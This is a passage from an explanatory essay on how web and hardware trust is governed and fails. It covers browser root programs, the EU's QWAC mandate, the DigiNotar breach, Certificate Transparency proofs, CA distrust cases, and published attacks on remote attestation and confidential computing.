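Shops, hospitals and governments depend on the decisions of root programs, which nobody elected. The European Signature Dialog (2023), a lobby group for European providers of electronic signatures, objected that "there is no recourse or oversight to browsers' decisions". Although such providers would gain from a right to recognition, the complaint is fair. An applicant can argue its case on Mozilla's mailing list, but Mozilla then decides, and publishing a decision doesn't give anyone a right of appeal. Website owners and agent operators could make the same complaint about the companies that compile admission lists for agents.

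Mozilla's defenders can point to how it has used its discretion. Ma and colleagues judged its program the most transparent of those they studied and the best at maintaining its list. They also looked at 30 roots that Microsoft trusted and no other independent program ever had. Mozilla had rejected seven of these, and the CAs had abandoned their applications to Mozilla for another four after critical review. Three of these eleven roots belonged to the governments of Brazil, Korea and Tunisia. Mozilla rejected two of the three because they had subordinate CAs that were secret or insufficiently disclosed.

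A public mandate therefore doesn't guarantee that a CA is well run. But this doesn't mean private companies should choose which CAs count, and they don't agree with each other, as Microsoft's more permissive list shows. A public body could in principle apply Mozilla's standards and also hear appeals.

### The European Union's attempt to overrule them

The EU has tried to take part of the decision away from the browser makers. Under its electronic identity regulation, eIDAS, national trusted lists show which companies are "qualified" providers. These companies can issue qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which link a domain name to the verified name of a company or person, much as EV certificates do. Talks with browser makers about accepting QWACs date back to 2018, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as cited in iTnews Asia's *EU row over certificate authority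 mandates continues*. A revision of eIDAS that became law in 2024 made acceptance compulsory.

Opponents worried most about interception. Last Chance for eIDAS points out in *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?* that any CA in a root store can issue a certificate for any domain. A government could approve a provider that browsers must then trust, and press it for a certificate for tickets.example. If the government could also divert traffic inside its borders, it could pose as the ticket seller and read what customers type without triggering a warning. A CA already in the root stores could enable this too, but a browser maker is free to remove it. Opponents feared that the new law would take away this freedom.

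Mozilla led a campaign against the proposal. OpenSSF's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU eIDAS Regulation* (2023) warned that browsers might have to accept roots that did not meet established security standards. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called the text ambiguous and noted that browsers' existing requirements went further than the law's in some respects. The Internet Governance Project argued that letting each member state designate CAs could fragment the web.

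The European side was divided over these concerns. In 2022 ENISA had called for browsers to be able to distrust individual bad QWACs, and for a transparent body to handle such cases. The signature providers accused their opponents of spreading "serious misinformation".

The final text of Article 45 still obliges browser makers to recognise QWACs and to display the holder's identity in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt for their first five years as browser makers. The regulation also bars mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond its own. Article 45a allows a browser maker to take precautionary measures against an identified certificate or set of certificates, but only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must report them to the Commission, the supervisory body, the certificate's holder and the provider that issued it. The supervisory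 body then investigates. If the certificate keeps its qualified status, the supervisory body must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

The European Union answers the interception argument in recital 65 of the preamble to the 2024 revision. The recital limits recognition to the link between a domain and the person or company behind it, and leaves browser makers free to handle web security, domain authentication and encryption as they think best. On this reading, Firefox can keep requiring a certificate from a CA in its own root store before it opens a secure connection, and use the QWAC only to display a name. A government with a forged QWAC could then put a false name on a page but not intercept the connection. This protection is weaker than it would be in the body of the law, because a recital guides how the articles are interpreted but doesn't create rights itself.

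Much therefore depended on the technical rules. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) found that conflicting information about the dispute was circulating and that many of the arguments depended on choices nobody had yet made. The Commission was supposed to settle the reference standards by May 2025 and did so that December. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) repeats the wording about browser makers' freedom, again in the preamble. It allows a QWAC to stand alone, or a website to have a separate QWAC that is bound to its ordinary certificates.

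The second design keeps the two jobs apart but is harder to build. According to Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*, the browser has to process a new header, fetch the binding and check a new kind of signature, while the website's owner has to obtain several certificates and keep the binding correct. The first design is simpler, but its single certificate has to satisfy both the EU and the browser makers. In October 2025, Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, asked in *eIDAS Implementing Act* that qualified providers not have to join browsers' root programs. This request suggests that providers still expected to need the browser makers' approval.

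Browser makers have begun to comply. Debian's copy of *qwac.cc*, a source file from Chromium, the project on which Chrome is based, contains code for recognising QWACs. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced support from Firefox 153, and Mozilla's bug tracker shows that the change covers Firefox on desktop but not on Android. European law now requires Firefox to display the names in QWACs, but Google's experiment with EV certificates suggests that few people will notice them.

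The Commission's standards apply from 6 January 2027. If a browser maker wanted to reject a qualified provider that the provider's national supervisor wanted to keep, Article 45a would favour the supervisor, and the browser would have to continue displaying the names in that provider's QWACs. Recital 65 suggests that the browser maker could still refuse to rely on that provider for encrypted connections.

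## How bad certificates are found and failing authorities removed

The ticket seller picks one CA, but its customers' browsers trust dozens and will accept a certificate for tickets.example signed by any of them. Someone who wants to impersonate the seller, or any other website, can therefore look for the most careless CA in the root store, however careful the site's own CA is.

Each additional CA makes this worse. If a browser trusts *n* CAs, and each has a probability *p* of issuing a dangerous certificate in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does so is

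1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 50 CAs had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a made-up figure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40% a year. A CAA record, which names the CAs that may issue for a domain, doesn't remove this risk, because each CA has to look up the record and obey it. An intruder who controls a CA's computers can skip that step.

### DigiNotar

An intruder took control of a Dutch CA, DigiNotar, in 2011. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the findings of the security company Fox-IT, which investigated the attack. The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June and reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware module designed to prevent copying. But once a member of staff had activated a key with a smartcard, anyone who controlled the servers could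 use it. Some of the servers were signing revocation lists automatically, so the keys they used must have been active.

The first false certificate dates from 10 July. Fox-IT eventually identified 531, but it couldn't be sure it had found them all, because DigiNotar had kept its records on the same servers and the intruder had tampered with those records.

DigiNotar noticed the problem on 19 July, when a routine automated test that had been out of order started working again and showed that the certificates issued didn't match back-office records. Staff revoked the false certificates they found and believed by the end of the month that the matter was under control, but they had missed one that covered every address ending in google.com.

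During August somebody used that certificate to pose as Google, almost entirely to people in Iran. Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers used OCSP to check with DigiNotar that the certificate was still valid. DigiNotar hadn't revoked the certificate because it didn't know it existed, but its server recorded the queries. They came from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people is much less certain, because a household or office can share one address and some older browsers never sent such queries.

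The attack came to light on 28 August, 49 days after the first false certificate was issued, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a Chrome warning on a Google support forum. Chrome had rejected a certificate that the ordinary rules allowed, because Google had built in an extra check for its own websites' certificates. A ticket seller whose website was impersonated this way would have had no browser of its own in which to build such a check.

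DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company and put its own director in charge, and most of the remaining browser makers then rejected DigiNotar too. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Nobody could safely keep trusting the certificates of its honest customers, because the intruder might have made certificates that matched genuine ones in everything except the key. Even so, DigiNotar's government certificates stayed in use until 28 September, and most of its other public certificates until 1 November.

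### Putting certificates on the public record

Two years later, three Google engineers proposed a way for website owners to see certificates that they hadn't requested. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, described public logs that anyone can read and to which operators can only add. For the ticket seller's certificate, the process works like this:

1. The CA drafts the certificate, adds a marker that makes browsers refuse the draft, signs it and sends it to several logs. Engineers call the draft a precertificate.
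2. Each log checks that the draft leads back to a root on its list. This keeps out spam and ties each entry to a CA that can be held responsible.
3. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), by which its operator promises to add the entry within a fixed time.
4. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
5. The log adds the entry and periodically signs a single hash that summarises its entire contents.
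6. When a customer opens the ticket site, the browser checks the timestamps against the public keys of logs that its maker recognises.

The draft is necessary because the timestamps have to go inside the certificate, which the CA can't change after signing. Laurie and colleagues treat a wrongly issued draft as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate, so a CA can't excuse itself by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

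A signed timestamp is still only a promise. To let outsiders check that the operator keeps it, the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left at the top. Here is a log of eight certificates, *c*0 to *c*7, where h0 is the hash of *c*0, h01 combines h0 and h1, and so on:

```
                  root
             /            \
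         h0123            h4567
        /     \          /     \
      h01     h23      h45     h67
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h0  h1  h2  h3   h4  h5  h6  h7
```

Changing any certificate changes its hash and every hash on the path from it to the root. Finding a different certificate that leaves the root unchanged is infeasible.

Suppose *c*2 belongs to the ticket seller. To prove that *c*2 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h3, h01 and h4567. Anyone who has the certificate can compute h2 and then

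h23 = H(h2, h3)

h0123 = H(h01, h23)

root = H(h0123, h4567).

If the result equals the root that the operator signed, the certificate is in the log. (The full definition puts a different byte in front of certificates and pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.) This is an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* certificates. For a log of a billion entries,

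log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9,

so 30 hashes are enough. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes up 960 bytes. Without it, a checker would have to fetch a billion hashes, or 32 gigabytes, just to rebuild the root. Doubling the log to two billion entries adds one hash to the proof.

An operator might also try to delete an embarrassing entry later. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that an older version of the log is the beginning of the newer one. Suppose a checker saved the signed root when the log held only six certificates. The operator now supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The checker combines the first two, which must give the old root, and then all three:

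old root = H(h0123, h45)

new root = H(h0123, H(h45, h67)).

If the operator had altered or removed any of the first six entries, no set of hashes would satisfy both equations. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For a billion entries, that is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, one for the victim and one for everybody else, with valid proofs for each. To catch this, people who have seen different signed roots must compare them. If no consistency proof connects the two, the operator's signatures prove the fraud. Browsers don't wait for these proofs while a page loads. They accept the signed timestamp, and others can check later whether the operator added the certificate to the log as promised.

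The proofs protect the log's integrity, but they can't show whether the ticket seller asked for a particular certificate. To find certificates it didn't ask for, the seller needs a monitor, a program that reads all new entries and reports any with the seller's name. A CA can still issue a bad certificate under Certificate Transparency (CT), but CT makes it difficult to issue one that browsers will accept without also publishing the evidence.

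### Who runs the logs, and who insists on them

Google, Cloudflare and several CAs, including DigiCert and Sectigo, operate logs. Let's Encrypt logs every certificate it issues and invites all publicly trusted CAs to use its logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* (2026). A CA can safely run a log because outsiders can check the tree and browser makers don't rely on a single operator.

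The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer. The logs must belong to at least two operators, so an intruder at a CA that runs its own log would still need a timestamp from another operator. Chrome refuses certificates that don't comply, which makes logging nearly compulsory for an ordinary website. Since 15 June 2026, Google has also required every CA in its root store to log the draft before issuing the certificate.

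CAs have fewer logs to choose from in practice than the rule suggests. According to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, most CAs use logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and only Let's Encrypt seems to spread its certificates evenly. Stradling pointed out in *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (November 2025) that Sectigo ran all the logs that Apple then listed as usable for certificates expiring in 2027. Other operators had logs waiting for Apple to promote them. At about the same time, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* (2025), someone at Google mistakenly set a waiting period of 70 days for two new logs instead of the usual 30. Such mistakes can leave CAs with too few logs to satisfy the browsers.

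An outdated browser gives less protection. If Chrome hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days, it stops requiring timestamps, so that it won't reject good certificates recorded in logs missing from its list. Firefox and Edge do the same.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Public logs help only if someone reads them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) candidly describes how Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for that IP address between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare uses the address for a service that looks up domain names. Anyone who held one of these certificates and could divert traffic might have impersonated the service to people whose software trusted Fina.

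Fina said it had been testing its own systems and that somebody had entered the wrong address. The certificates named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the domain names on them didn't exist, so Fina can't have checked who controlled them. It revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour, perhaps as part of the tests. Others stayed valid for weeks, and one for more than three months.

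All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but more than eighteen months passed before Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, described them on Mozilla's mailing list on 3 September 2025. Three were still valid at that point. Cloudflare had already received two private warnings through its vulnerability-reporting programme and misjudged both. It answered Zhang's public message within 34 minutes.

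Few companies are better placed to spot such certificates than Cloudflare, which runs CT logs and sells a service that warns customers about unexpected entries. But its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its own domains because it had too many names and certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand. A ticket seller with three domain names would find reviewing alerts much easier, but it would first need to know that monitors exist.

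Luck also played a part in the discovery, because Fina could have tested its systems without logging the certificates. Browsers require timestamps, but most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but accepts that it probably couldn't have seen an attack close to the victim.

The harm was limited because only some software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included it, but Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's didn't. Cloudflare contacted Microsoft at 12:16 on 3 September, and by 21:27 Microsoft was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

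### Removing a CA without breaking its customers' sites

Browser makers can block individual certificates or stop trusting the CA entirely, but suddenly removing a CA would put warnings on thousands of websites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

The timestamps in the logs allow a CA to be removed gradually. Google announces a cut-off date, and Chrome continues to accept the CA's certificates whose earliest timestamp falls on or before that date but rejects newer ones. Customers can keep their existing certificates until they expire and then buy from another CA. The log operators sign the timestamps, so Google doesn't have to rely on the issue date in a certificate, which a CA could falsify.

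The main precedent is Symantec, as Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* notes. Symantec was one of the largest CAs when Google and Mozilla lost confidence in it in 2017, after it had repeatedly issued certificates improperly and failed to supervise partners that issued them in its name. Under a timetable Google set out that year, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Sites had about a year to prepare, but they had to replace certificates that hadn't expired. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which supplied the replacements.

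On 27 June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, gave the reasons. Entrust had broken the shared rules many times, sometimes knowingly. It had also reported incidents late and incompletely, blamed others and failed to keep its promises to improve. Google traced this behaviour back more than six years. Entrust had sent two reports on how it would change, but Google found the second only superficially better than the first.

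In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024), Entrust's chief executive replied that the company was disappointed and committed to improvement. He also told customers, in a statement quoted by Red Sift, that the events behind the decision had "no security implications". On that view, losing the whole browser market looks harsh, because Google listed mostly poor compliance and poor explanations and didn't accuse Entrust of letting an attacker obtain a certificate.

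A CA that reports small errors late and doesn't find their causes gives browser makers reason to doubt that it would handle a large one better. They favor the sanction because they would rather act on that doubt than wait for an attack. In DigiNotar's case, the company knew for 40 days that an intruder had issued certificates in its name, while the people at risk didn't know. However, Google has a conflict of interest in imposing the sanction, because it also runs a CA, Google Trust Services.

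In 2025 Google acted against two more CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites compliance failures, broken commitments and a lack of measurable progress. Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) dates this behaviour to the past year but doesn't list each failing the way Dickson did for Entrust. The decision also affected certificates issued in the name of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, so a government's involvement didn't protect a CA. Google warned both companies that further breaches could lead to earlier removal or limits on the names they could certify.

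Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, received notice on 10 July 2026. Since June, Google's policy has required that roots in Chrome serve only websites, and Firmaprofesional's root also supported certificates for timestamps, email and smartcards. Google didn't allege that the company had issued a bad website certificate. Writing for the company, clopez (2026) acknowledged in *Firmaprofesional* that it had ignored three messages from Google about the policy or its own progress. It had also twice confirmed in surveys that it intended to comply. The company accepted the phase-out, and by the end of August it had moved all its public website certificates to DigiCert's platform. About 950 of its own certificates had yet to expire.

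| CA | Notice given | Cut-off in Chrome | Days of notice | Certificates issued before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 137 | Valid until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 62 | Valid until expiry |
| Firmaprofesional | 10 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 82 | Valid until expiry |

Google originally gave Entrust until 31 October, then moved the date to match a new version of Chrome. A site that renewed on the last permitted day could have used its Entrust certificate until December 2025, almost eighteen months after the announcement. As certificate lifetimes get shorter, sites will have less time to switch. With 62 days' notice and 47-day certificates, the last site would have to switch within 109 days of the announcement.

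Root stores usually remove roots for reasons other than misconduct. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (Wilson, 2026) lists dozens of changes to Mozilla's store, most of them made because a root was old or its owner had asked for its removal. Mozilla planned to remove four roots of AffirmTrust, Entrust's other brand, and to stop trusting two Entrust roots for websites. Wilson directs users of those two roots to roots run by Sectigo.

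A CA that asks for more time may not get it. Izenpe, a CA in Spain's Basque Country, asked Mozilla to postpone a change scheduled for 15 April 2026 (d-fernandez, *IZENPE*). Mozilla's April list still gave that date as Izenpe's cut-off.

### Is any CA too large to remove?

Symantec's removal suggests that size alone doesn't protect a CA from being removed. But the process took over a year, and a large competitor bought the business. Removing Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, would be harder.

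A slow removal might be possible. If Google gave Let's Encrypt the same 62 days as Netlock, its last 90-day certificates would expire 152 days after the announcement. Many sites that renew automatically could switch by pointing the same software at another CA. But the other CAs would have to handle the extra demand, and many owners of small sites set up their certificates years ago and wouldn't hear the news until visitors saw warnings.

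An emergency would be worse, because nobody could give five months' notice while an intruder was issuing certificates. CT would still help. Chrome could set the cut-off at the time of discovery and reject anything the intruder issued afterwards, since no honest log would backdate a timestamp. Earlier certificates would be in the public logs, where domain owners could look for false ones, so Chrome might not have to reject them all as browser makers did with DigiNotar's. This depends on owners checking the logs, and Cloudflare's experience suggests they may not. Software that ignores the logs would also remain unprotected.

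A hasty response can also do damage. The Security Now podcast episode *DigiCert does it right* (2026) describes how Microsoft's "heavy-handed response" to a security lapse at DigiCert briefly removed trust from millions of Windows systems.

The largest CAs can probably expect more patience than Netlock received, which weakens the threat of removal where a failure would affect the most people. Browser makers can also impose lesser penalties, such as restricting a CA to certain names. Mozilla has also tried to make drastic action less disruptive. *Reflections on 2025 and Areas of Focus for 2026* (Wilson, 2025) recalls that Mozilla's 2025 policy sets clearer expectations for how CAs should plan to revoke certificates in bulk. Browser makers can more easily discipline a CA that can replace millions of certificates quickly, and such a CA is also less likely to need disciplining.

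### What made the threat of removal credible

Browser makers could remove these CAs partly because the evidence was public. Google requires CAs to publish a report on every incident, however minor they think it is, and Dickson could build much of the case against Entrust from the company's own reports. The logs also let outsiders find evidence. Zhang could show, without Fina's cooperation or access to its computers, that Fina had issued certificates for an address that belonged to someone else.

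Customers of a rejected CA could also get an equivalent certificate from any other CA in the root stores. DigiCert's *Entrust Distrust Banner* offered to help Entrust's customers move. The rejected CA could stay in business by selling certificates that another company issued. Entrust did this with SSL.com, according to Cloudflare, and Firmaprofesional did it with DigiCert. After removal, these companies had to rely on another issuer but did not necessarily lose their customers, which made removal easier for browser makers to impose.

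Finally, a few companies control most of the software that checks certificates, and they can update it quickly. DigiCert gives Apple's cut-off for Entrust as 15 November 2024 and Mozilla's as 30 November, so Google, Apple and Mozilla all acted within 19 days of one another. If thousands of independent programs had each needed to decide, Entrust could have kept selling certificates for use with the programs that hadn't dropped it. But Apple's rules prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's root store, so Google's cut-off didn't apply there, and Chrome's iPhone users had to wait four days for Apple's.

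## How a device proves what it is running, and how the proof fails

The ticket seller's certificate doesn't show what software the seller's server is running. The seller may not know either if it rents the machine. Suppose it rents a server from a cloud company to process card payments, and doesn't want the cloud company's staff to see the card numbers. The seller keeps its payment records encrypted, so the server needs the decryption key to read them. Before sending the key, the seller wants proof that the server is running the approved payment program, not a copy altered to leak the numbers.

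With remote attestation, a chip in the server records which software started and signs a report about it. A certificate can't prove which software a server is running, because anyone who can alter the program can probably use the server's private key too.

### The parties to an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for these systems, which the IETF published as RFC 9334. Here it is, applied to the rented server:

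| Term | Meaning | In the seller's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The device whose software is in question | The rented server |
| Evidence | The device's claims about itself | A signed report containing hashes of the software |
| Manufacturer's endorsement | The hardware maker's statement that the device can measure and sign reliably | A certificate for a key inside the chip |
| Reference values | The values that the evidence should match | Hashes of the approved software |
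| Verifier | Whoever checks the evidence | A checking service, or the seller itself |
| Attestation result | The verifier's conclusion | The software matches, or it doesn't |
| Relying party | Whoever acts on the result | The seller, deciding whether to send the key |

The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the "passport" pattern, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the "background check" pattern, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

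With a passport, a server can show the same attestation result to many relying parties, and the verifier doesn't need to know who they are. But the server's software may have changed since the verifier issued the result. A background check is more current, but it requires the verifier to be available for every request. The relying party also receives the evidence, which can reveal a lot about a device and its user.

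In both patterns, the relying party needs the verifier's key as a trust anchor, and the verifier needs the chip maker's key. If the seller checks the evidence itself, it needs only the chip maker's key.

### From start-up to a signed report

Suppose the server starts a bootloader, then the operating system's kernel, then the payment program. Permanent code in the chip hashes the bootloader before running it. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, and the kernel hashes the payment program. These hashes are the measurements *m*1, *m*2 and *m*3.

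The chip stores them in a register that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend it:

new value = H(old value ∥ measurement),

where ∥ means joining two strings together. Starting from zero, the register takes these values:

*r*1 = H(0 ∥ *m*1)

*r*2 = H(*r*1 ∥ *m*2)

*r*3 = H(*r*2 ∥ *m*3).

The final value depends on all three programs and on their order. Now suppose somebody has altered the kernel. The bootloader measures the kernel before running it, so the register holds some wrong value *w* instead of *r*2. The altered kernel then controls the machine and can extend the register with any value. But to hide the change, it would need an *x* for which

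H(*w* ∥ *x*) = *r*3,

and finding one is infeasible. Restarting the machine sets the register back to zero, but the bootloader then measures the altered kernel again.

With the seller acting as verifier, the rest of the process works like this:

1. The seller sends the server a new random number, *n*.
2. The chip returns *r*3, *n* and a signature, Sign(chip's private key, *r*3 ∥ *n*).
3. The seller checks that *n* is the number it just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
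4. It checks the signature against the chip's public key, then follows the certificates from that key up to the manufacturer's root.
5. It calculates the expected *r*3 from the reference values and compares it with the value in the report.

If everything matches, the seller sends the decryption key.

Nothing measures the permanent code in the chip, so the seller has to trust the manufacturer for that code. The random number proves only that the chip signed the report recently. The measurements may date from when the server started, months earlier, and they won't change if an attacker has since broken into the running program. A matching hash also doesn't mean that the approved program is free of bugs.

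### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud companies usually divide a server into several virtual machines and manage them with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read everything in their memory. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine and are supposed to keep the hypervisor out. Engineers call such a protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's older SGX protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

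The report now describes the seller's virtual machine instead of the whole server. In principle, it remains trustworthy even if the cloud company's hypervisor is malicious. On AMD's chips, a small separate processor measures the virtual machine's initial memory and signs the result, along with the version of the firmware that protects the machine. Oasis' *A Cup of TEE, Please* explains that TDX identifies a virtual machine by five values, held in registers that accumulate hashes as the machine starts.

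The firmware version matters because researchers keep finding bugs in firmware. AMD's earlier technology used the same signing key before and after an update, so anyone who extracted it by way of an old, faulty version could forge reports for the new one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD changed this for SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a chain of further secrets. In simplified form,

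*s*(255) = root seed

*s*(*v* − 1) = H(*s*(*v*)),

and firmware version *v* gets only *s*(*v*), from which the chip makes its signing key. An attacker who learns *s*(7) can calculate *s*(6) and everything below it, but would have to reverse the hash to reach *s*(8). Once AMD has fixed a bug in version 8, the seller can therefore refuse reports from version 7, and a key stolen through the old bug becomes useless. This protects the seller only as long as the root seed stays secret.

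### Reports from the wrong machine

Suppose the seller's program also uses an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) to look for fraudulent payments. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs contain their own signing key, which Nvidia certifies, and can sign a report on their firmware and settings. The seller then has two reports to check and two manufacturers to trust. It also has to know that the processor and the GPU are in the same computer. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a lead part in a device can collect evidence from the other parts and add evidence about how they fit together. But an attacker who controls the lead part can present a report from a GPU in another computer.

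The connection between the seller and the server has a similar weakness. After checking the report, the seller sends its decryption key over an encrypted connection, so it needs to know that the machine at the other end produced the report. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could make a client check a genuine server's report but encrypt its data to a malicious server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The attacker doesn't need to forge a report, because the client receives an accurate one from the genuine server. The researchers tested seven methods of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

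### Phones

On a phone, the relying party is usually the company behind an app, and it may have reason to distrust the phone's owner.

With Android key attestation, the app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a key pair and passes on a random number from the company's server. The phone returns a chain of certificates that normally ends at a Google root. The certificate for the new key records whether the phone started an approved operating system, how recent its security updates are and which app asked for the key. With Apple's App Attest, the app creates a key in the iPhone's secure hardware and Apple's servers certify it. The company's server checks Apple's certificate once and afterwards accepts requests that the app signs with that key. This shows that the requests come from the company's own app on an Apple device, but the server doesn't get a list of hashes to compare.

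Android's attestation keys have leaked. Phone makers used to install them in the factory, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that a key made outside a device has to exist unencrypted at some point. Protection at that point can range from secure silicon to a locked door. Copies of leaked keys circulate online, and people who have modified their phones use them to sign reports that describe the phones as unmodified.

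Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but revoking one can affect many phones because they share it. If every phone had its own permanent key, apps could use it to track people, so Android's compatibility rules suggest sharing one key among at least 100,000 phones. If a factory worker leaks that key, revoking it makes attestation fail on every phone in the batch, including those nobody has tampered with.

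Google's newer system, remote key provisioning, avoids this trade-off. Each phone generates its own key, the manufacturer registers only the public half, and Google issues short-lived certificates over the internet. Google can then stop renewing the certificates of a single compromised phone. Google made the system optional in Android 12 and required it from Android 13. CAs made a similar improvement when they shortened certificate lifetimes. But remote key provisioning doesn't replace the factory keys in older phones, so a company that wants to keep serving their owners has to accept those keys, including leaked ones that Google hasn't yet found.

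### Cheap attacks on expensive servers

Server chips are harder to attack than phones, but the equipment needed to attack them has become cheap. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a memory module and the motherboard. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Published | Memory type | Technologies affected | Cost of equipment |
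|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 |

WireTap's researchers got a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel's checking software accepted the reports they forged with the key. The price figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of its inventors work. When TEE.fail extended the threat to current servers, Schneier (2025) noted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that WireTap and Battering RAM had worked only on older DDR4 memory.

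In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign a report for any machine, even one with no protection. They built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, although an earlier estimate had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000.

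They also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation without extracting an Nvidia key. They forged the Intel processor's report and paired it with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. A chatbot interface then passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. Their result was narrower on AMD's chips, where they extracted keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine but not the chip's own attestation key.

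*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that falsifies an attestation report without extracting the attestation key. The attacker starts a virtual machine containing any software they choose and replaces its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then produces a valid report containing the false measurement. Even perfect protection of a manufacturer's keys therefore doesn't guarantee that a signed report is true.

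These attacks exploit a compromise in how server chips encrypt memory. The version of SGX for personal computers had stronger protection, but it covered only 512 megabytes, according to Chuang and colleagues. To cover up to a terabyte, Intel weakened the protection. The encryption became deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and someone watching the memory can learn from repetitions. The chip also stopped checking that memory is current, so it can decrypt an old value that a newer one should have replaced, which is the gap DDRop uses.

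### Attacks that need no visit

All of these attacks require physical access to the server. Several attacks from 2026 require only control of the server's software, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. A follow-up attack in September, described in XCA's *Mior* (2026), achieved the same result by a different method.

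The most damaging result for AMD's system of versioned keys came in May, when Shen and Qin extracted the root seed, *s*(255), from an EPYC Milan processor, part of the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the seed can calculate every other secret in the chain, and so can forge a report for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet. Refusing old versions therefore doesn't protect the seller from reports forged with that chip's seed. Shen and Qin didn't demonstrate the attack on later generations.

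All three of these attacks affect AMD, but that doesn't show that Intel's chips are safer. AMD published part of its firmware's source code in 2023, and an outside researcher soon found several errors in it. Intel's firmware may contain errors that fewer people have had the chance to find.

### One key, many machines

A forger with a chip's private key doesn't need the chip any more. The check

Verify(chip's public key, report, signature)

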